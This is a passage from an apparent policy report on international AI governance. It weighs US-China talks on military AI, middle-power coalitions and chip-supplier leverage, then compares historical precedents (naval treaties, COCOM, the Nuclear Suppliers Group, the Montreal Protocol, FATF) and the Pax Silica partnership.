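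It is doubtful whether the channel works yet, since there is no public evidence that it is operating. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. By early December neither government had publicly reported using the channel, though they may have used it in private, or no incident may have seemed serious enough.

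Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which said only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding Bessent described.

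TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also haven't defined a major operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. A drone swarm that picks its own targets might comply under the first reading but not the second. Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden was narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons, and those decisions were much easier to define.

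The meeting took place the same week as the autonomous weapons conference in Geneva, where both governments could have supported a written rule on human control. An oral understanding commits them to less, because each can interpret it as it likes.

Competition over chips continued throughout. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the American restrictions on renting chips abroad came out days before the Shenzhen summit, and the departments of two members of Trump's delegation, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had helped draft them. The leaders announced no major breakthrough and seemed to rely on their personal rapport to contain the dispute. VOA reports that in Shenzhen Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He called the technology "almost completely good", a view far from the belief that MIRI's coalition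 depends on.

In these talks, governments have so far accepted no limits on training, no inspections and no penalties. The talks could still lead to more, because governments that share methods for testing models will find it easier to agree later on what makes a model dangerous.

### Could middle powers start without them?

One proposed agreement would have middle powers deter superintelligence projects anywhere, including in the United States and China. It would succeed only if its members could make a project's backers lose more than they hoped to gain, which would be difficult if the backers expected a permanent lead over every other country.

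Researchers at Oxford have drawn up a blueprint for joint AI development, which would make participating countries less dependent on foreign models and so less vulnerable to another cut-off like the one in June. But a joint project would need many chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and American companies own some of that.

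The two ideas also conflict. A group that tried to build the most capable systems would find it awkward to punish others for doing the same, unless it accepted a limit on its own project that outsiders could check. Leicht warns that the United States and China may see any initiative from middle powers as an attempt to catch up.

Macron has so far relied on persuasion. On 9 November he brought together around 50 leaders, company heads, researchers and others in Paris and online, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments and developers promise a common framework for testing advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection.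 Developers promise to disclose known risks, let independent experts evaluate their systems and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm across borders.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the seven companies that took part. Getting developers to sign the same text as governments is an advance on most earlier declarations, because the companies have the information that evaluators need. But the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

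Macron later suggested that market access should depend on accepting the Call's principles, which would add a penalty for refusing. Participating governments could impose it under their own laws, without asking the United States. A developer that refused independent testing would lose customers in those countries, so one that earned a lot there would probably comply.

However, the threat would have little effect on a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal research, or on a military project that sold nothing. It would also hurt the countries that enforced it. If a leading developer refused the terms, hospitals and businesses there would lose access to its models, much as foreign users lost access to Anthropic's in June. Washington might also retaliate with tariffs. A large group of countries could withstand these losses more easily than France alone, so the proposal depends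 on how many of the 18 leaders who signed the Call would be willing to close their markets.

Britain is trying to include the largest powers in an AI agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027 that would cover human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate.

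The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, quotes an unnamed senior figure calling the approach almost a "coalition of the willing". But the G20 includes the United States and China, and Burnham would need both to approve. They have already agreed to G20 principles that discourage new regulatory bodies. Without them, he could probably get stronger wording from a smaller group, but the result might look much like the Paris Call.

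### What four suppliers could withhold

The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have more direct power over AI projects than most middle powers. American export rules can bar their companies from selling certain goods to China but cannot force them to sell to the United States. Each government could use existing or new export controls to block those sales without American consent. The timings in the table are rough estimates.

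| | What it could withhold | When the refusal would start to hurt | How the United States might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines and maintenance | After a year or more for new machines, sooner for maintenance | Refuse to supply American parts for the machines |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within months, as stocks ran out | Buy more from Micron and restrict American tools |
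| Japan | Specialised chemicals and chipmaking equipment | Within months for some chemicals | Impose tariffs and pay others to produce substitutes |
| Taiwan | Leading AI chips | Almost at once for new deliveries | Expand factories at home and threaten to reduce military support |

Japan used this kind of power in 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. It tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and it did not need American permission to do so. South Korea responded by looking for other suppliers and supporting domestic production, and the two governments later settled the dispute.

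A refusal by the four suppliers would greatly limit what American companies could build next, though the companies could keep using the chips they already owned. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of the compute in use a year from now will be new. The suppliers could therefore do a lot to stop a project that needed far more chips than its owner had, but little to stop one that was nearly finished.

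They would also be threatening an ally. Export controls already deny China the best lithography machines and much of the advanced memory and chips, so most of the four's unused leverage is over the United States, which helps to defend three of them by treaty and supplies arms to Taiwan. Their companies would lose some of their best customers, too. The four do have physical leverage over the two great powers, contrary to Leicht's claim that middle powers have none, but they probably would not dare to use it on their own.

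Acting together would reduce the risk for each of the four governments. If South Korea alone withheld memory, Washington could punish it, but punishing all four would damage the supply chain that American companies depend on. The four might also make modest demands, such as independent testing of models trained on new chips, which Washington could accept more easily than a ban. But none of them has proposed using its exports this way.

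### Writing rules before governments want them

Leicht thinks that the main governments do not yet want an agreement, and that institutions designed before those governments' incentives change are likely to fail. The United States sees little to gain, and both it and China would have to reveal closely guarded information to inspectors. He thinks many advocates of international rules misread the problem as one of coordination, which a clever enough design could solve.

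Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for chip access, Leicht expected those outside the top tier to bargain hard at the highest level. He saw little sign of this and concluded that many foreign ministries did not understand what was at stake.

Even a good compromise might collapse before negotiations end. The European Union's AI Act began as technical product legislation. As AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early text, reopened it with different priorities and nearly let the Act fail. A treaty would take years to write, and governments could change their minds about AI several times in that time.

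Leicht therefore expects agreements to follow a shock, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen or a race that has become too expensive, as the naval race had before the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Leaders would settle a narrow problem at a hasty summit. His preferred model is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. That deal did not last. The Treaty of Versailles also shows how badly leaders can negotiate when they are angry and ignore their experts.

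Events in 2026 partly support Leicht. Leaders agreed on the incident channel and the understanding on military AI without first building an institution, and both are narrow. But Leicht also thought the chances of a "wake-up call" were shrinking, and concern has since grown quickly in some places. On 30 November Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although it stressed its uncertainty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent the issue had become since he took office in July. Trump, whose agreement matters more to any coalition, has not changed his position as much.

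Preparation can still be useful. Leicht wants experts to keep workable proposals "in the drawer", short enough for leaders to adopt one part without the rest. Scher and colleagues argue for starting early because a halt will become harder to verify if chips spread to more countries and AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Rules adopted only after a crisis might therefore not work. Their complete treaty is much longer than anything Leicht expects leaders to adopt in an emergency, but they also describe stages by which states could build up to it.

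Some preparations take too long to leave until a crisis. Leaders can adopt a short text overnight, but secure chip meters would take years to develop and deploy. Engineers could start on the meters now, and governments could set up registries and train inspectors, before anyone decides which states will belong to a coalition.

The list of founders can stay open longer, because it may depend on the crisis. If criminals used a freely available model to start an epidemic, many countries would have a reason to act together. If an AI incident brought the United States and China close to war, the two would probably settle the rules between themselves, and their chip suppliers might have little influence.

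## Have rules written by small groups spread to other states before?

For an AI coalition's limits to last, other states would have to join later or at least follow its rules. Small groups of governments have tried to spread rules this way for battleships, computers, nuclear equipment, refrigerants and bank transfers. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the bank transfer standards, but the battleship treaty never gained a sixth party.

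### Letting states in one at a time

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) point out in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. They argue that starting small can be a rational strategy, because admitting states in sequence can keep an agreement deeper than inviting every state to help write it.

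Suppose nine states are deciding how strictly to regulate AI, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each prefers a different level and, under a consensus rule, blocks anything stricter. If all nine negotiate, they agree on level 1. If the three strictest negotiate alone, they agree on level 7 and can then offer membership to any state that accepts that level. If membership is valuable enough that outsiders will accept rules up to three levels stricter than they prefer, the states that prefer 4, 5 and 6 will join, and the group will have six members at level 7.

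Consensus would have made an agreement among all nine states very shallow, but it now protects the deeper agreement because any founder can stop the others from loosening it. Majority voting would remove that protection as the group grew. If all nine states were members and voted by majority, the five that prefer level 5 or lower could lower the rules to level 5, however strict the founding text was.

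The strategy will probably fail if outsiders can get the benefits of membership elsewhere, since they will have no reason to accept stricter rules. It also takes time. The three states that stay out of the group of six carry on as before. That is tolerable if each state's restraint helps a little, but not if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The example also assumes the founders never change their minds. A consensus rule stops newcomers from outvoting them, but it does not stop a powerful founder from pressing the others to agree to an exception.

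### Five navies and no newcomers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest of these precedents to a deal between the leading AI powers. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) gives rounded limits of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty required deep cuts, and the signatories had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of ships to meet its limits.

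The Washington Naval Treaty had no penalties beyond the risk that the other members would start building again. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the two largest powers partly because its moderates feared what an arms race would cost. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a mutual limit would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. Members benefited from the others' restraint, and nobody had to withhold any other benefit.

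The five already had most of the world's capital ships, so they tried to strengthen the rules rather than recruit more parties. In the London treaty of 1930, they agreed not to begin any replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936 (text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The treaty also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan, because France and Italy would not accept those limits.

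The Washington treaty was due to last until the end of 1936, and any party could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, by which time its government wanted a fleet equal to the largest. The treaty that followed in 1936 limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the total size of fleets. Britain persuaded Germany and the Soviet Union to accept similar limits on ship design in 1937, so the rules reached new states only after they had become much less demanding.

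The United States and China together have about four fifths of the world's AI compute, so a limit that both accepted would likewise cover most of the activity even if no other state joined. It would also last only as long as both governments preferred it to a race. AI developers could put more effort into training runs just below a compute threshold, much as the navies built cruisers up to the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons each.

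Each of the five powers in the Washington Naval Treaty could build its own warships, so the others had no supplies to cut off when Japan left. China, by contrast, still relies partly on foreign chips, memory and chipmaking machines, so an AI coalition could penalize it by withholding them, at least until China could replace them.

### From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1950 the United States and a few West European allies began to coordinate their export controls against the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It had no founding treaty. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses, including computers, and agreed not to sell them to communist states. By 1989 COCOM had 17 members, made up of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

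Exceptions to COCOM's export controls needed every member's consent, so any government could block another's sale, and this made the controls strict. But COCOM could not punish a member that sold anyway, and the pressure to comply came from the United States. A 1951 law allowed it to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s, after a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, Congress banned imports from both companies for three years.

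COCOM's rules also spread to states that never joined. In the 1980s neutral countries, including Austria, Finland and Switzerland, tightened their own export controls, largely to keep their access to American technology. They did so without a vote on which goods COCOM restricted. An AI coalition could spread its rules in much the same way, by supplying chips only to countries that prevent their resale.

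COCOM closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 states, including Russia, and has since grown to 42, more than twice as many as COCOM had. Its obligations are much weaker than COCOM's. Members still agree on common control lists and tell each other about some of the sales they refuse, but each government alone decides whether to grant a licence, and the arrangement is not directed against any particular state.

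The end of the Cold War probably caused both the larger membership and the looser rules, so this case doesn't show that a larger group must have looser rules. Governments no longer agreed on whom to keep the technology from, and would have wanted looser rules even in a group of 17.

Wassenaar also works by consensus, but there the rule loosens controls, because a single objection keeps a new technology off the list. Additions have been harder to agree under this rule since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several members have responded by adopting matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment without waiting for the full group. A coalition controlling chip sales would therefore be strict if every member had to approve a sale, but it would seldom block one if every member had to agree to the refusal.

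Today's chip controls resemble COCOM's in the goods they cover, the countries that take part and their reliance on the United States. The Soviet Union copied Western computers and stole others, but its own machines stayed years behind, which fits the view that cutting off a rival's supply can delay it for a long time. But COCOM provides little evidence about whether a coalition could enforce limits on AI development, because its members restricted their exports and not their own use of computers, and the Soviet government could not have earned access by submitting to inspections.

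### The exception for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven suppliers (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany) began meeting to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but members enforce them by refusing to sell to buyers that do not meet them.

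For three decades, the group grew and its rules became stricter. In 1992 the members agreed to require most buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, not only those using imported equipment. By 2008 the group had 45 members, including China, which joined in 2004. New members were mostly states that could supply nuclear goods and were willing to accept the existing guidelines, in line with Downs and colleagues' theory.

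India could not meet the inspection condition because it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would try to change American law and "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Three years later, the suppliers met in Vienna to discuss an American draft, and after three days they adopted an exemption for India by consensus, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

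The exemption let members sell nuclear goods to India's inspected civilian facilities without requiring inspections of its other facilities. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), India committed in return to align its export controls with the group's and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) adds that the members would keep consulting each other about how the arrangement worked.

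WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" because it waived comprehensive inspections for a state outside the treaty. Singh welcomed the decision as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and the end of decades of isolation (*Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, Outlook India).

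The exemption extended the group's export rules to a significant supplier outside it, but the members gave up their most demanding condition for that country, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group. Any of the 45 governments could have blocked the decision, but none did once the United States made it a priority. China then supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, arguing that an agreement made before China joined the group covered them.

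The members later took back some of what they had conceded. In 2011 they banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Hindu reported that the Indian foreign minister told parliament that India's partners must "fully honour their commitments" under the 2008 exemption. The United States has supported full Indian membership since 2010, but China has opposed it, and India is still not a member.

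An AI coalition would face similar temptations. A government with a large market and a useful location might want advanced chips without inspections of its military data centres, and the leading supplier might grant an exception for the sake of good relations. Each exception would make the next harder to refuse. The coalition would also start from a weaker position than the nuclear suppliers, who could already rely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to define which states had accepted the obligations and on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors to check compliance. No treaty or agency does this for AI.

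When supplier states refused to sell to India, they slowed its civilian nuclear programme, which was short of uranium, but India still developed its own reactors and weapons. A state determined to have its own AI chips might also accept decades of higher costs.

### The ozone treaty

Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The UN Environment Programme hosted the negotiations and any state could join, so the protocol was not strictly a minilateral coalition. But it could take effect with only 11 ratifications, provided that those parties accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI agreement could use a similar rule and take effect once its members held a given share of the world's compute.

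At first the parties mostly agreed to stop increasing their use of CFCs. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets a limit of 150 per cent of 1986 levels for the 18 months from July 1991 to December 1992, which is the same annual rate as in 1986. The original text also required rich countries to halve their use by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had about ten more years to comply.

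The protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later had to ban imports of products containing them. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. A company in a country that stayed out would therefore lose more customers as more countries joined.

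The later text, also published by UNEP, has two provisions that a chip coalition could copy. A state that has not joined can avoid the restrictions if the parties find that it meets the limits and it has submitted supporting data. And a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A government that had joined in 1987 could not keep all its trading rights while refusing the stricter rules that came later, so the parties could add obligations and governments would still have an incentive to accept them.

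Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009, 20 years after it entered into force, according to the WTO. It is the clearest case here of an agreement that both gained members and tightened its rules. But it is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed, because other incentives arrived at about the same time. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China and India, which had held out for such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes that they could sell at a profit.

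Compliance has depended as much on questioning governments as on penalizing them. By the mid-1990s the committee that handles violations had asked 16 governments to explain why they persistently failed to report their data. Four did not cooperate, but half brought figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before it. Some evidence suggests that trade terms also affect what countries do after joining. Countries that signed new regional trade agreements went on to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their targets, except where the agreement had provisions on those chemicals.

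Outsiders can partly check whether the ban on CFCs is working by measuring the air. In 2019 scientists used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Outsiders could not detect a secret training run this way, because it leaves no such trace across a border.

Only a few producers made CFCs and AI chips at first, and in both cases members of an agreement can restrict trade in the product they want to control. But a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. Developers have no comparable substitute for a very large training run, so they would lose much more by giving one up. Nor did any government expect to gain a lasting advantage over its rivals by emitting more CFCs.

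### A list that banks read

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It recommends that governments criminalise money laundering and make banks check who their customers are, but its recommendations are not legally binding. FATF has grown to only about 40 members, but most of the world's governments have committed to its standards through its nine regional partner bodies. Most of those governments had no vote on the standards.

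FATF's founders at first relied on members reviewing each other and did not want to use blacklists, but in 2000 FATF began listing other countries. It now keeps a blacklist of countries that are not cooperating and a grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how a country gets onto the grey list. A team of about five experts examines its laws and then visits for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the report, settle its wording, and may then place the country on the list.

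Foreign banks' compliance systems may rate customers in a grey-listed country as riskier, which makes payments slower and loans harder to get. Grey-listing does not itself restrict any transaction, but the banks' response lets FATF put pressure on a country without requiring each member government to impose sanctions.

Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, measured the effect in 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. Their data run from 2000 to 2024, though coverage is best between 2005 and 2022. Listed countries tend to have weak institutions that would deter investors anyway, so simply comparing them with other countries would be misleading. They instead compared each country with its own past and used machine learning to choose control variables from a large set. They also looked for a sudden change in the flow of money in the quarter when FATF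 published its decision, because a country's other problems would not usually worsen at exactly that moment.

Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $650 million to $1.3 billion for a country that produces $50 billion a quarter. The sudden change at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

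Other estimates differ a great deal. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found, using data from 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP, which would be $3.8 billion for the same country. The paper also cites payment records showing that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the number they sent.

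*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing a country led international banks to move money elsewhere. Kida and Paetzold put Morse's estimate at about 15 per cent of bank inflows, but only ten of the countries in her sample had been listed. The same comparison with all 47 listed countries and 88 never-listed ones gives a fall of less than 3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Listing probably reduces inflows somewhat, since the newest study uses more data and a better design, but the larger estimates deserve caution.

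The threat of being listed may matter more than the harm listing causes. Officials and business groups in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reforms because they feared being listed. Governments may keep responding to this fear even if it is exaggerated, as long as few of them test whether it is justified.

### New laws and old habits

Morse found that listing by FATF significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that FATF rates 96 per cent of states as compliant or largely compliant with its requirement to criminalise money laundering.

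Evidence that conduct has changed is much weaker. Leaked records showed that bankers at HSBC in Switzerland had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, another leak, showed that banks and law firms around the world had routinely dealt with tax evaders, corrupt officials and organised criminals. Nershi notes that when researchers posed as risky customers, many banks failed to screen them properly. Wealthy countries, which wrote the standards, were among the worst offenders in some of these studies.

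Lagarda and Verastegui measured money moving through formal channels, not money laundering, so the fall in inflows shows that the penalty hurts but not that it reduces crime. Some of the missing inflows may have moved to informal transfer services or cryptocurrencies, where governments see less.

A coalition that rewarded countries for passing AI laws could get a similar result. A government might satisfy the coalition's lawyers by requiring a safety assessment for every large training run, but employ nobody able to judge the assessments. In its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, FATF has tried to address this problem by giving more weight to whether a country's system works in practice. The coalition's inspectors would need to do the same from the start, by examining training runs as well as laws.

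FATF is a good model for rented computing, because cloud companies, like banks, provide a continuing service and can refuse a customer in a listed country. It is a worse model for chips that a country already has. Banks use the lists partly because their regulators may fine them for handling dirty money. Without a similar risk of fines, cloud companies would have little reason to turn away paying customers.

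### Why some rules spread

These cases are famous partly because they achieved something, so they cannot show how often small groups succeed. They do allow some comparisons.

| | How the rules spread | Universal treaty alongside | Substitutes for what members limited or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Only through later and weaker agreements | None | Cruisers and other ships, in part |
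| COCOM | Allies consented, some under American pressure, and neutral states followed to keep access | None | Soviet copies and stolen goods, costly and inferior |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | By consent | None for most of the goods | Suppliers outside the group, for some goods |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Suppliers joined by consent, and buyers faced refusal | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Domestic production, slow and costly |
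| Montreal Protocol | By consent, with money for joining and trade losses for staying out | The protocol itself became universal | New chemicals, increasingly cheap |
| FATF | Members joined by consent, and other states faced listing | UN conventions on drugs, organised crime and terrorist financing | Informal and digital payments, of limited use to a whole economy |

The rules that reached the most countries had help from universal treaties. The ozone agreement was itself one. FATF and the nuclear suppliers could tell outsiders that they were enforcing obligations most states had already accepted at the UN. This counts against replacing the UN with a small coalition, and suggests that even a weak UN agreement on AI could help a coalition get others to follow its rules. COCOM had no such treaty to rely on, but its members shared an adversary and most of them depended on the United States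 for their defence.

Consent and pressure produced different kinds of change. Founders who consented to naval limits destroyed ships, but one of them later withdrew. Pressure from FATF spread laws to countries that had shown little interest in them, but it has been much less successful at getting banks to apply them. The Montreal Protocol combined consent and pressure, and the countries that gave up CFCs had a reason to join and the money to keep their promises.

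A rule is easier to keep when there is a cheap substitute for the harmful activity, as there was with new coolants. But cheap substitutes for a good that members withhold make the penalty easier to bear, as Indian reactors did to some extent. An AI coalition may be at a disadvantage on both counts, since nothing yet replaces the largest training runs and other chips may eventually replace the ones it controls. Giving members access to tested models could reduce the number of countries that want to train their own.

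Pressure worked best on countries that needed something from the group and could not easily get it elsewhere. Lagarda and Verastegui found that grey-listing hurt emerging and developing economies most, along with countries more open to trade. China joining the Montreal Protocol is the only case here of an outside major power accepting deep limits while facing a trade restriction, and China also received money and extra time. None of the groups, by refusing sales, got a rival great power to give up a technology it considered vital to its security.

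## Is Pax Silica the start of such a coalition?

Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, already includes most of the states that control chokepoints in chipmaking. Some members have agreed on what they want to protect from theft and sabotage, but none has agreed through the partnership to limit or test the AI systems its own companies build.

### Who has signed

The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). By April 2026, India, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates had joined. The Netherlands attended the launch but signed only in June, on the same day as the European Commission. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the Dutch government had wanted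 to move together with its European partners. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, puts the membership after the June summit at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

Taiwan's status is unclear. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* described it in the spring as a partner that had not signed, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest. Bean's count suggests that Taiwan takes part in the group but does not establish that it has signed the founding declaration. Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, may therefore have a lower standing than countries that make none.

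On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still counted only the United States and nine partners, and by early December there was no clear evidence that any of the four had signed.

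The Commission had earlier expressed reservations about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the effect on the EU's freedom to regulate, according to Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*. A footnote to the declaration addresses the concern about the word by explaining that some participants use "super intelligence" to mean simply artificial intelligence.

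### What the signatories undertake

In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies shaping the AI economy. They encourage joint work on models, chips, minerals, energy and data centres, and want to reduce "excessive dependencies" on suppliers they do not trust.

The San Francisco Declaration is more concerned with security. The table summarises its main points, using the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

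| Subject | What the signatories agree | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and illicit transfer | To safeguard technologies that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage | Which technologies and which actors |
| Infrastructure | To safeguard the ports, transport, communications, energy and digital systems behind AI supply chains against disruption, hostile control and data leaks | What security measures to take and who pays |
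| Enforcement | That it is important to cooperate in enforcing their own policies | Whether anyone must adopt or change a policy |
| Economic coercion | That it is important to coordinate their efforts against it | What they would do if a member came under pressure |
| Working groups | To set them up | Their powers, budgets and deadlines |

The State Department has proposed five working groups to cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes one group's task as creating economic hubs that attract AI investment. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), governments at the San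 Francisco meeting discussed what the groups could produce in six months. That period would end in about May 2027.

Neither declaration appears to create a legal duty. The signatories recognise, affirm, encourage and intend, and neither text contains the word "shall", which treaty drafters normally use for obligations. Key4biz describes the San Francisco Declaration as a non-binding political agreement that provides no money and does not divide production among the signatories. VOA makes the commitment sound firmer, reporting that the signatories say they will work together to stop theft and smuggling, but the text only describes safeguarding these technologies as a "shared endeavor" and does not specify what anyone must do.

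Pax Silica sets no safety rules for AI developers either. The founding declaration calls trustworthy systems essential to security without defining "trustworthy". The San Francisco text covers technologies whose "misuse" could pose significant risks, which might include a model that could help design a pathogen. If thieves stole such a model for a hostile government, the declaration would at least be relevant. But a government could sign both texts and still let a company train the model without any safety assessment.

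Another text from the June summit, a joint statement on AI signed by thirty-five economies, discourages strict rules. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government could argue that a modest testing requirement is compatible with growth, since customers may prefer tested models, but a cap on training runs would be harder to defend.

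The declarations provide for no inspectors, compliance reports or penalties. Access to American technology could reward members for keeping promises, but members have not attached conditions to it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the offer of access did not yet carry licensing requirements, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule that Washington had abandoned. But national export laws still apply. The US chip rule of November 2026 introduced licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, a Pax Silica member from the start.

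The Pax Silica declarations don't specify what a state must do to join. The Atlantic Council expects new members to join because they fill gaps in the supply chain. Among existing members, Australia contributes minerals, the United Arab Emirates capital and South Korea chipmaking. Bahrain signed the June statement without becoming a member, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Critics cited by Bean complain that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico. By contrast, any country could earn a place under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. Choosing members for what they add to supply chains may make those chains stronger, but it gives outsiders no reason to regulate AI in the hope of joining.

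### Three governments that changed their export controls

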